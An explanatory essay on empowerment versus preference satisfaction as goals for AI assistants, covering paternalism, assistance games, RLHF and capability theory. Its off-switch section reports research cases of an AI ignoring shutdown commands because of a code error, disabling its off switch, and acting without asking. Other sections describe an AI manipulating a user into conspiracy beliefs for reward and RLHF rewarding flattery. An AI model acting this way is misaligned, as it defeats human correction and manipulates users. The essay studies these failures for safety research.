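# Empowerment versus preference satisfaction as goals for AI systems

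## Two ways for an AI system to help a person

Researchers have mainly discussed two goals for AI systems that help people. The first is preference satisfaction, where the system tries to bring about what the person wants. The second, which machine-learning researchers usually call empowerment, is to increase the person's capacity to do or bring about things and let them decide how to use it.

The two aims often lead to the same act, but not always. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, imagine a person who wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person through, or it could push the objects aside so that the person can walk. Either way the person reaches the far end, but they remain the main actor only in the second case. Du and colleagues' point is that nobody has drawn a clear line between helping people with a task and doing it for them. They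 do not claim that clearing the path is always better. A patient with a newly broken hip would presumably rather be carried, but two months later, under a physiotherapist's orders to walk, the same patient might not.

Unlike the hallway robot, the robot in a second example from the same paper does not know where the person is going. It operates four doors, A to D, and the person is heading for C. A robot that uses goal inference, which means estimating a person's goal from their actions and then helping with that goal, wrongly infers that the goal is B. A goal-agnostic robot, which does not estimate what this particular person wants, looks at where the person could go and opens both B and C. It leaves the other two closed because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. Opening them would not increase the person's capacity, which in this sense depends on the places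 they can actually reach.

The choice between satisfying people's preferences and empowering them matters more as the helper becomes more capable. A weak robot leaves people to do most things for themselves, whatever its goal. If a helper can do nearly everything better than the person, how much the person still does depends largely on the helper's goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) starts from the worry that automated decisions could gradually take power away from people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might begin with people working alone losing out to teams of people and AI assistants, whose work may express human values less faithfully. If AI systems later displace people from economic and cultural roles, people also lose the actions through which they influenced those systems. Speed makes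 both goals harder to pursue safely, because a very fast system may bring about the wrong outcome, or open up the wrong options, before anyone can correct it.

Software assistants already face a version of the hallway choice. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) describe a programmer who accepts a large block of suggested code and then spends time repairing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. They trained an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. AI developers do not always choose between the two aims. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, described the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers. The company's announcement of one edition, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, combined both aims in a single principle, saying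 that models should help users make their own best decisions and work to understand users' goals.

### What "what the person wants" can mean

Preference satisfaction is not yet a definite aim, because "what the person wants" has several meanings. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things that an AI system could align with:

- instructions: what the person tells the system to do;
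- expressed intentions: what the person means by the instruction;
- revealed preferences: what the person's behaviour shows that they prefer;
- informed preferences: what the person would want if they were rational and well informed;
- interests or well-being: what is objectively good for the person;
- values: what the system morally ought to do, by the standards of an individual or a society.

The first four concern what a person wants, and for most purposes they reduce to three. A stated request is what the person explicitly asks for. An inferred preference is what the system concludes the person wants, based on behaviour or ratings. An idealised preference is what the person would want if better informed or more reflective. Expressed intentions fall between stated requests and inferred preferences, because understanding a request takes some inference.

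Suppose a tenant's heating has failed, and every Monday the tenant asks an assistant to write to the landlord about it. An assistant that acts on the stated request writes a letter each time, whether or not the earlier letters had any effect. Getting exactly what one asks for can also be harmful, as it was for King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. The stakes are much lower for the tenant, but an assistant asked for "something really angry" may write an angry letter even if it doesn't help.

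An assistant that acts on inferred preferences looks at what the tenant has done with earlier drafts. If the tenant has always cut the paragraph asking for a rent reduction and has rated short letters highly, the assistant concludes that the tenant wants short letters with no mention of money. That may be right, but the tenant may also have cut the paragraph out of fear of eviction, or because the sum was wrong. Gabriel points out that many different sets of preferences would make the same behaviour the best choice, so behaviour alone cannot settle which set a person has. He adds, following the economist Amartya Sen, that people adapt their wants to their circumstances. Someone who has spent years in cold flats, for example, may ask for very little.

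An assistant acting on idealised preferences could produce a quite different document. A tenant who knew the law and had thought the matter over might want to stop the weekly letters and send one formal notice with a deadline, so the assistant drafts the notice. To do this, it has to model what a better-informed tenant would want, and errors in that model are hard to detect because nobody can observe such a tenant. Better information also doesn't guarantee a sensible or decent wish. Gabriel cites David Hume's view of reason, on which a person can be fully informed and reason faultlessly about means, yet still aim to harm themselves or someone else.

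The last two targets do not depend on what the tenant wants. An assistant that served the tenant's well-being might press for repairs even if a fully informed tenant would rather avoid a dispute. An assistant that followed moral values would also have to consider the landlord, and would not mention a burst pipe that the tenant had invented.

The list has no separate entry for capacity. The closest is well-being, because Gabriel's account of it draws on the theory of human development, which says that people fare well when they can exercise certain core capabilities. But a person can favour the capacity aim without accepting that theory, for instance because they distrust a machine's guesses about what people want.

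An assistant that aimed to build the tenant's capacity might fill in the letter's address, dates and record of earlier complaints, but leave the tenant to write the sentence on whether to withhold rent. It might also explain how a formal notice works, so that the tenant can write the next one alone. The tenant might find this tiresome after several weeks, and it may not do the most for their capacity. A finished letter that gets the heating repaired leaves the tenant with a warm flat and a free evening, which both widen what the tenant can do. The capacity aim can therefore favour doing the whole job, so the two aims differ over more than how much work the assistant should take over.

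People do ask AI systems to write letters like this, as well as more personal ones. In conversations with the assistant Claude, Sharma and colleagues found users who repeatedly asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send the results unchanged. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted. Sharma and colleagues class an outcome as disempowering if a person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. By this definition, someone who sends an AI-written public comment that misstates their position is disempowered, even though they could still have written an accurate one. Other writers more often use "disempowerment" to mean a loss of capacity, which can only be judged against a baseline, such as what the person could do before or could do without the assistant.

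### Paternalism

Much of the argument between the two aims concerns paternalism, which in rough terms means overriding or bypassing a person's own choice for that person's good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a more exact analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another when three conditions hold together:

1. The act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
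2. That person has not consented to it.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise serve their interests, values or good.

Suppose the tenant's draft contains a threat to withhold rent, and the assistant deletes the threat without telling the tenant because it could lead to eviction. On a natural reading, all three conditions hold. The second would not hold if the tenant had told the assistant to delete anything legally risky. The third would not hold if the assistant had deleted the threat to spare the landlord's feelings, though the deletion might still be wrong for other reasons.

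Dworkin regards the first condition as the hardest to pin down. Lying to someone, or withholding information they have a right to, clearly interferes. He is less sure about a father who distrusts one child's handling of money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend in the first child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has taken away. Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* used a narrower definition, which required interference with a person's "liberty of action" and described the person as coerced. He also denied there that laws requiring truthful advertising are paternalistic, since they only provide information that a rational person would want before deciding. The treatment of information matters for AI assistants because they mostly affect people through words. Adding a warning beside the tenant's threat would not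 count as interference on Dworkin's account, but hiding a legal remedy from the tenant might.

The second condition requires only that the person has not consented. They need not have refused, and may not even know that anything has happened, which is common for people who use software. The third condition mentions a belief, and it is unclear whether an AI system has beliefs in the ordinary sense. A workable substitute is the reason the system's objective, or its developer, favours the act.

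Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only with a person's choice of means, when those means are likely to defeat the person's own ends. For example, a weak paternalist may force people to wear seatbelts if they really do prefer safety to convenience. A strong paternalist will also interfere with ends, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if they prefer the wind in their hair. Silently correcting a legal mistake that would defeat the tenant's claim is weak paternalism, while steering the tenant towards confrontation when they care more about good relations than about heating is strong paternalism. The definition leaves open whether either kind is ever justified.

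### States, actions, policies and rewards

Most of the technical work on both aims uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get the highest numerical score it can. A state is a description of the whole situation at one moment. In the hallway, it describes where the person, the robot and each object are. An action is something the person or the robot can do in that state. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) treats the person and the robot as separate agents, each with its own set of actions, and the current state and both actions together determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Everyone who acts has a policy in this sense, including people who act foolishly or have no settled goal.

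The same terms apply to text. In Ellis and colleagues' setup, the state is the program written so far, and the assistant's action is a suggested continuation. The programmer either accepts or rejects the suggestion and keeps typing, or declares the program finished.

A reward is a number that scores what happens at each step. A discount factor, written γ and usually set between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times its full value. If R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on, the system tries to make the following sum as large as possible on average:

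R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Suppose carrying the person down the hallway takes two steps, clearing it and letting them walk takes five, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when the person arrives and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, carrying is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and clearing is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the robot carries the person. With γ = 0.99, the values are about 0.98 and 0.95, so the robot still carries the person, but carrying is only slightly better.

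Now suppose the reward at each step is the number of rooms the person could reach on foot. Carrying leaves the objects where they are, whereas a cleared hallway stays open and keeps earning reward after the person has passed. If γ is high enough for those later steps to count, the robot clears the way. The two aims differ here only in the reward. In an assistance game, a standard model for preference satisfaction, the reward belongs to the person and the AI system has to work out what it is. Du and colleagues instead use the sum of a general reward, which covers matters such as avoiding collisions, and an estimate of the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight the designer chooses.

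The words "on foot" matter a good deal in this example. A person whose robot will carry them wherever they point has considerable control over where they end up. A measure that counts every means of getting somewhere, including asking the robot, could rate the robot as highly as a clear hallway. If the measure counts only walking, the robot adds nothing. A designer who wants to increase human capacity has to decide whether to count what people can do only through the machine.

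### The points of dispute

Supporters of the capacity aim claim that it is less paternalistic because the system does not have to decide what is good for anyone, but a critic can reply that somebody still decides which capacities count. The two sides also disagree about whether having more options means getting what one wants. Heitzig and Potham work from the hypothesis that a system can be both safe and useful without knowing anyone's actual goals, while Du and colleagues found that inferring goals worked better when the system had a short and correct list of possible goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that empowerment helps people obtain reward, but the proof assumes, among other things, that their possible goals are spread evenly over all the states the world could be in. Most of the experiments have used grid worlds, games and code completion, and it is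 uncertain how far their results apply to a tenant with a cold flat. Sharma and colleagues found higher approval ratings for conversations with more potential to disempower the user, which could mean that pleasing people weakens them or that people sometimes want to defer. Bystanders affected by the assistant may also lose options as the user gains them. It is still unknown whether a very capable AI system that pursued human power would let people correct it, or would first gather power of its own so that it had more to give.

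## The case for satisfying preferences

The tenant with the broken heating knows things an assistant would struggle to find out, such as how cold the flat gets at night, how the landlord reacts to pressure and how much a quarrel would trouble them. Such knowledge is the main reason for an AI system to aim at what people want. People misjudge their own interests fairly often, but they usually have better evidence than a helper does, and they have to live with the result.

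Supporters also argue that someone has to choose any alternative goal. If a developer chooses independence, or having many options, the developer's picture of a good life replaces the tenant's. One tenant may want to learn how formal notices work, while another just wants the letter written and the evening free. An assistant that satisfies preferences would teach the first tenant and write the letter for the second. It builds people's capacities wherever they want that, so its defenders can fairly ask what a separate goal of building capacities would add, apart from help that people did not want.

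Mistakes about what a person wants are also easier and quicker to correct than a mistaken theory of the good life. An assistant that drafts a letter for a tenant can ask before sending it, and the tenant can say if it is too harsh.

The idea has a long history in economics. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a tradition that treats preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare, on the grounds that people's well-being rises as they get what they prefer. A designer of AI systems can use this proxy without believing that welfare consists in getting what one wants, as long as people's wants are a better guide to their welfare than any other information the system has.

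In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives three principles for building machines on this basis. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Russell makes the machine uncertain because people cannot always put their values and needs into words. King Midas got into trouble because his wish was final. A machine built on Russell's principles would treat the wish as evidence of what Midas wanted and keep looking for more evidence.

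### The assistance game

The mathematical model behind these principles is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as an improvement on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a person's behaviour what reward would make that behaviour the best choice. They saw two problems with giving a robot the reward it had inferred. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should not adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare filters are.

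The game has two players, a human and a robot, and runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a value of θ (theta), a number or list of numbers that fixes what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot knows only how probable each value is.
2. The human and the robot both see the current state, and each chooses an action.
3. The state and the two actions produce a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot. This one reward counts for both players, but the robot cannot observe it directly.
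4. The robot revises its probabilities for θ in the light of what the human did, the state changes, and the players choose again.

Both players try to maximize the discounted sum of these rewards. Since they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so the designer doesn't need to program either as a separate goal.

An example from the same paper shows how the inference works. The human wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human moves first and makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. At the start, the robot treats every value of θ as equally likely.

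Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is higher, and the robot knows this. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a value of θ after an observation is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the probability of that observation if the value were correct. The robot sees two staples. Every value below 1/3 predicts this with certainty and every value above 1/3 rules it out, so the robot now spreads its belief evenly between 0 and 1/3. The average of that range is 1/6, and the robot does best by acting as if θ were exactly 1/6:

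- 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75;
- 50 of each are worth 50 × 1/6 + 50 × 5/6 = 50;
- 90 paperclips are worth 90 × 1/6 = 15.

The robot makes 90 staples. Without watching the human, it could do no better than making 50 of each, for a value of 50. With one observation, it achieves about 67 on average across the possible values of θ.

The example also shows why a person might teach the robot. If θ is 0.49, a human working alone should make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. By making one of each, the human loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that, in the best joint plan, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

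Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a grid navigation task, with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that collected as much reward as possible. However, an algorithm played the human's part, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow the best joint plan.

Assistance games are also hard to solve computationally. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. But Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still describe exact solutions as intractable in general. They identify a class of games that a robot can solve exactly because the human's first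 action settles what the goal is, and they tested their method on a block-building task far simpler than assisting millions of users.

### Why an uncertain AI would accept being switched off

Supporters of assistance games also claim a safety benefit. An AI system with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it will not reach the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about what the human wants can instead give the system a reason to let people switch it off.

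In their game, the robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise.

Russell illustrates this with an assistant called Rob, which is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the numbers. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of saying yes, which is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance of saying no, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, more than booking at once.

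In general, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best choice, is the smaller of two quantities:

gain = min { P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

Here P is a probability and E an average. One quantity is the expected benefit from cases where the action is good, and the other is the expected harm from cases where it is bad. For the hotel, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and the expected harm is 0.4 × 20 = 8. The gain from asking is the smaller of the two, 8, which is the difference between asking (18) and booking at once (10). The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. So a robot that only cares about getting Alice what she wants has a reason to leave her in charge of the off switch.

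Rob's reason to ask first can become very weak, though. If Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely, it is 90% sure that Alice would approve. Booking at once is then worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5.

### When the reason to wait fails

A little human error is enough to cancel a gain of half a point. Neth notes that Rob might mishear Alice, taking a yes for a no or the reverse. If this happens one time in twenty, asking is worth only about 38.5, and Rob does better to book the hotel without asking. Even an error rate of just over 1% makes booking the better choice. When Rob was less sure, with values from −40 to 60, asking remained better until the error rate reached about 31%. An AI that is nearly certain therefore has a reason to wait only if the human almost never makes mistakes.

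An AI should sometimes not defer to the person it serves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related finding by Milli and colleagues that an agent with a good model of an imperfect human can serve that person's preferences better by departing from their literal instructions. Supporters of preference satisfaction can accept this, because they never meant it to require obedience. But an AI that was mistakenly confident in its model of a competent adult would treat that adult the same way as the toddler.

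*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this could happen. In its example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the human knows which. The AI's code has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it calculate the risky action's value as 2 or 54. The faulty AI then takes the risky action whatever the human advises, and in 5% of games the human gets −50. Giving the human a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty AI has no reason to follow that either. The AI is uncertain about what the human wants, but it does not consider that its own code may be wrong. Carey finds that the human can again benefit on balance if the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, at least until the AI finds a way around it.

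The human in the hotel example also knows everything that matters, which is unlikely with a very capable AI. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an AI that has obtained code to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

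| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs version 1.0 code without asking and waits only with version 2.0 code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an AI that shares the goal of a perfectly rational human sometimes does best to act without asking. If the AI could pass on everything it had observed, it could always wait. But Garber and colleagues also prove that letting the two communicate in a limited way can make the AI wait less often than if they couldn't communicate.

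Neth questions a more basic assumption of the argument, that the AI values information. An AI will value information if it maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. But a designer might prefer an AI that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such an AI can have reason to avoid information that might mislead it. Most real systems also cannot update their beliefs exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out that if the robot can learn what the human wants in some other way, it may do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

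These results make the off-switch argument conditional but do not refute it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find that when the human is only partly rational, uncertainty about the human's utility is still necessary but not sufficient for the AI to leave its off switch alone.

### Training on human ratings

The language models that people use every day were not trained by solving assistance games. Developers came to rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pursues a similar aim more crudely. Human raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

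1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. A lead of one point predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

The reward model stands in for θ, but the raters whose judgments train it are usually not the people who will use the assistant. They might judge a letter to a landlord, for example, without finding out whether it got the heating repaired. The reward model also typically gives each answer a single score, whereas the robot in an assistance game would consider a range of possible values for θ. Developers train the reward model before using it to train the assistant. A system trained this way lacks an uncertain robot's reason to wait. It may still ask clarifying questions, but only to the extent that raters or developers favoured them.

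Training has since moved beyond human ratings. Li describes some methods that use a language model to supply the comparisons and others, such as direct preference optimisation, that train the model on the preferences directly. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable results, such as writing code that must pass tests, and write rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Code that works may still not be what the user needed, and a company's rules may differ from what the user wants. A current assistant therefore follows several targets, and the individual user's preferences are only one of them.

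### Wants that are hard to read, or that change

All of these methods infer what people want from their behaviour, and observing more behaviour does not always make the inference more accurate. Suppose the assistant thinks a tenant is equally likely to want a rent reduction or not. It assumes that a tenant who did not want one would cut the paragraph about money nine times in ten, and that a tenant who did would cut it one time in ten. After one cut, it is 90% sure that the tenant does not want the reduction. After four cuts, it is more than 99.9% sure. But a tenant who is afraid of eviction might cut the paragraph nine times in ten while badly wanting the money, in which case the four cuts are no evidence of what the tenant wants. The assistant has become more confident without learning anything, and it has lost most of its reason to ask.

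People may also lack settled preferences for an AI to discover. Li cites an experimental study in which about half of the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference. *The Specification Trap* (2025) extends this argument with Isaiah Berlin's view that some values cannot be measured against one another. If Berlin is right, a person may have no single "true" utility function. Assistance games rest on the assumption that such a function exists, although the robot is uncertain what it is.

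Wants also change over time. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who for health reasons tells her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. She later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The goal of doing what Alice wants doesn't settle whether the assistant should place the order.

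Changing preferences are a worse problem when the AI can cause the change. In another of their examples, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI maximises the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them, the first three exposures add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Converting Bob is then the best policy for any interaction longer than two steps, even for an AI with no false beliefs about him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement have roughly this objective. They say standard RLHF resembles an objective that counts only a person's final judgement, because raters choose between answers after reading them. RLHF therefore rewards a model for winning raters over, even by flattery.

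Sticking to the person's original preferences is no safer. If Bob is already a believer when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him believing and pull him back if he starts to doubt. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

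### The replies and what they cost

Supporters of preference satisfaction have answers to these problems, and each has a price.

An AI that stays uncertain for longer keeps its reason to accept correction, but it is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies produces less value for the human, and that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. An assistant that never decided whether the tenant wanted short letters would be safe to correct but not much help. More uncertainty over θ also doesn't protect against errors outside the possibilities the designer included, such as Carey's sign error or the tenant's fear of eviction.

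The most natural reply is that the AI can ask, and in the tenant's case that may be enough. But questions take time, and the main off-switch results assume that human feedback takes no time or effort. The tenant's answer may also mislead if the tenant is embarrassed to admit being afraid. And when the AI has already changed what someone wants, asking comes too late, because Bob the believer will sincerely say he wants more of the same.

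An AI could instead serve idealised preferences, which would give it a reason to discount the conspiracy theories' effect on Bob. But someone would have to decide which version of Bob counts as better informed, which brings back the outside judgement that the case for preferences was meant to avoid. Idealising preferences also does not rule out harmful influence, because the AI would still make Derek a poet if its designers decided that his ambition was his ideal preference.

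Designers can also penalise influence itself. Carroll and colleagues examine a rule that forbids the AI to change how a person's wants would have developed without it. This protects Bob, but it also stops a tutor from getting a student interested in mathematics, and in most of their examples it leaves the AI with nothing to do. A milder option is to judge results by the wants the person would have had without the AI, but the AI can still push the person away from those wants to satisfy them. Making the AI consider only the next step removes its reason to change a person's wants for the sake of later reward. But it also makes the AI less capable and does not prevent influence that brings immediate reward, such as clickbait.

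Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows influence if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would consider the outcome at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. A therapy chatbot could meet this test by helping someone in a way they would endorse both before and after. But for Bob, the only policy that passes is to do nothing, even if he starts out as a believer. Carroll and colleagues think each of the eight objectives they compare either causes bad influence or does too little. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. If no useful action passes their test, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

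## The argument that supporting capacity is less paternalistic

Serving people's idealised preferences comes close to deciding for them. Supporters of the capacity aim think they can avoid this. Their argument has four steps:

1. A helper that acts on its own estimate of what a person wants picks the outcome for that person.
2. A helper that widens what the person can do leaves the outcome for them to pick.
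3. Picking an outcome for someone overrides or bypasses their choice more than widening their options does.
4. So the helper that widens options is less paternalistic.

Suppose an assistant concludes that the tenant with the broken heating wants to stay on good terms with the landlord, and sends a mild letter in the tenant's name. The tenant may only find out when the landlord replies. Another assistant explains the tenant's legal remedies and leaves the letter to the tenant, who can make it as mild or as fierce as they like. The argument is only about which assistant is less paternalistic. A tenant who is ill in a freezing flat may still be better off with the first assistant, and someone who accepts all four steps of the argument can still think that some paternalism is justified.

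*Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to very capable AI. It raises the concern that the values built into a powerful system could become almost impossible to change, even if they came from one person or group. A system that interprets what people say or do must judge what is good for them, and those judgements could become permanent too. The essay therefore looks for ways to "un-ask" the question of what people value, chiefly by having the system widen the range of outcomes that people can bring about. It acknowledges that this is close to a paradox, because a system cannot protect meaningful choices without some view of which choices are meaningful. It therefore aims to minimise paternalism rather than eliminate it.

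*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares a good assistant to a good parent, who enables a child to make important decisions instead of dictating the best outcome. This is an odd comparison to use against paternalism, since the word comes from the Latin for "father". Parents who want capable children still make them go to school, and an adult might well object to an assistant that forced them to learn something for the same reason.

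### Sen and Nussbaum on capabilities

The idea that helpers should support what people are able to do predates its use in AI. Heitzig and Potham write that several ethical traditions support a duty to empower others, especially people with little power. They cite Amartya Sen for the tradition that judges acts by their consequences and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum for the one based on good character.

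Sen began to argue in the late 1970s that neither people's resources nor their satisfaction shows how well off they are. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need far more money to get around a city than someone who walks, so they may be able to do less with the same income. Sen uses "functionings" for the things a person actually does or is, such as being well fed, and "capabilities" for the functionings within their reach. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person who is fasting has the capability to be well fed.

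Sen objects to using satisfaction as a measure because people adapt their wants to their circumstances, a point Gabriel borrowed from him. Sen cites a 1944 survey, taken the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although the widows were generally more deprived. A helper that responded only to complaints would have helped mainly the widowers.

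Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. She holds that governments should secure these capabilities for adults but generally let each adult decide whether to use them. For example, a government should make sure that everyone can eat properly, without stopping anyone from fasting. This view is close to step 2 of the argument, and it is capability theorists' main answer to the charge of paternalism.

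Adapted wants are a good reason to doubt preference satisfaction, but an awkward one for an opponent of paternalism to use. Anyone who says that a tenant asks for too little after years in cold flats is saying that the tenant is wrong about what to ask for. A helper could avoid judging this tenant by telling all tenants about rent reductions, but someone would still have decided that tenants need to know about rent reductions more than about, say, cheap blankets.

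### Help that weakens self-help

David Ellerman reached a similar position by thinking about development aid. His 2005 book *Helping People Help Themselves* also draws on writers on teaching, psychotherapy, management and community organising, who had all met the same difficulty. A helper wants people to manage without outside help, but provides it to get them there.

In *Helping self-help*, Ellerman (2007) calls the person receiving help the "doer" and describes two ways help can go wrong. A helper can override the doer's efforts by supplying a plan and rewards for following it. Ellerman compares such helpers to people in a helicopter above a maze, who see the way out and push the people below towards it. A helper can also undercut the doer's efforts out of kindness. If people receive aid for years because they are in need, the aid becomes a reward for staying in need.

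The industrialist George Pullman, whom Ellerman discusses, built a town with libraries, schools, parks and a gymnasium, where his workers had to live and pay him rent. When he cut wages but not rents during a depression, they went on strike, and their ingratitude baffled him. The reformer Jane Addams compared him to King Lear, because he had defined his workers' needs in terms of his own wishes and overlooked their need to run their own lives. Pullman may well have been right that his workers wanted parks and libraries, but he wrongly assumed that providing them gave him a claim on the workers.

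Ellerman also has a practical test for whether help merely enables people. Suppose a parent gives a daughter at college 100 dollars, hoping she will spend 50 of it on bus fare to visit her uncle and aunt. If the money comes with no conditions or moral pressure and she still makes the trip, she already wanted to go and only lacked the fare. If she gets the money only on condition that she goes, the parent has supplied the motive as well as the fare. An assistant passes the test if the tenant would use its explanation of formal notices for a purpose of their own. It fails if it praises the tenant for each notice sent, or keeps bringing the subject up until they send one.

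An AI system that pursued capacity too directly could fail this test. If it measured the tenant's letter-writing ability and did whatever raised the score, it could set exercises, offer rewards and hold back drafts. It would then be acting like Ellerman's helicopter pilots, even though its goal was the tenant's independence. Ellerman (2025), in *External Assistance to Autonomy*, concludes that helpers should work indirectly, by changing the conditions in which people act. He compares this to filling the fuel tank while leaving the steering wheel alone.

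The same paper quotes a test from John Stuart Mill, who approved of help if it gave people a better hope of success by their own efforts and did not replace their labour, skill and prudence. Mill was writing about philanthropy, but applied strictly to AI assistants, his test would rule out much of what people use them for, since a finished letter replaces the labour of writing one. Yet few people think that someone who hires a solicitor to write a letter has lost any independence. Ellerman himself makes exceptions for short-term relief, and accepts that direct delivery can work for something like vaccinating children.

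His evidence is that development succeeded best in East Asia, where official aid agencies had little to do with it, and that the agencies' efforts in Africa mostly failed. The comparison is weakened by the fact that agencies tend to send aid where conditions are worst. His point about incentives applies only partly to AI. A charity that gives to people because they are poor may reward them for staying poor, but an assistant will help a good letter writer as readily as a bad one. The tenant therefore gains nothing by staying unskilled, though they have less reason to improve. Experiments can test whether people actually lose skills this way.

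Ellerman's remarks on professional helpers may apply more directly. Following the social critic Ivan Illich, he argues that people who are paid to meet others' needs are working to eliminate their own jobs if they make those others independent. A company that sells subscriptions to an assistant is in a similar position, because a user who learns to write good letters might cancel.

### Nudging people or building their competence

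Public policy also faces a choice between steering people and making them more capable. A nudge changes how options are presented to make people more likely to choose a certain one, without forbidding any or changing their cost much. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan is the usual example, because most people stay in a plan if leaving it takes some effort. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrast nudges with what they call boosts, which build people's competence to make their own choices.

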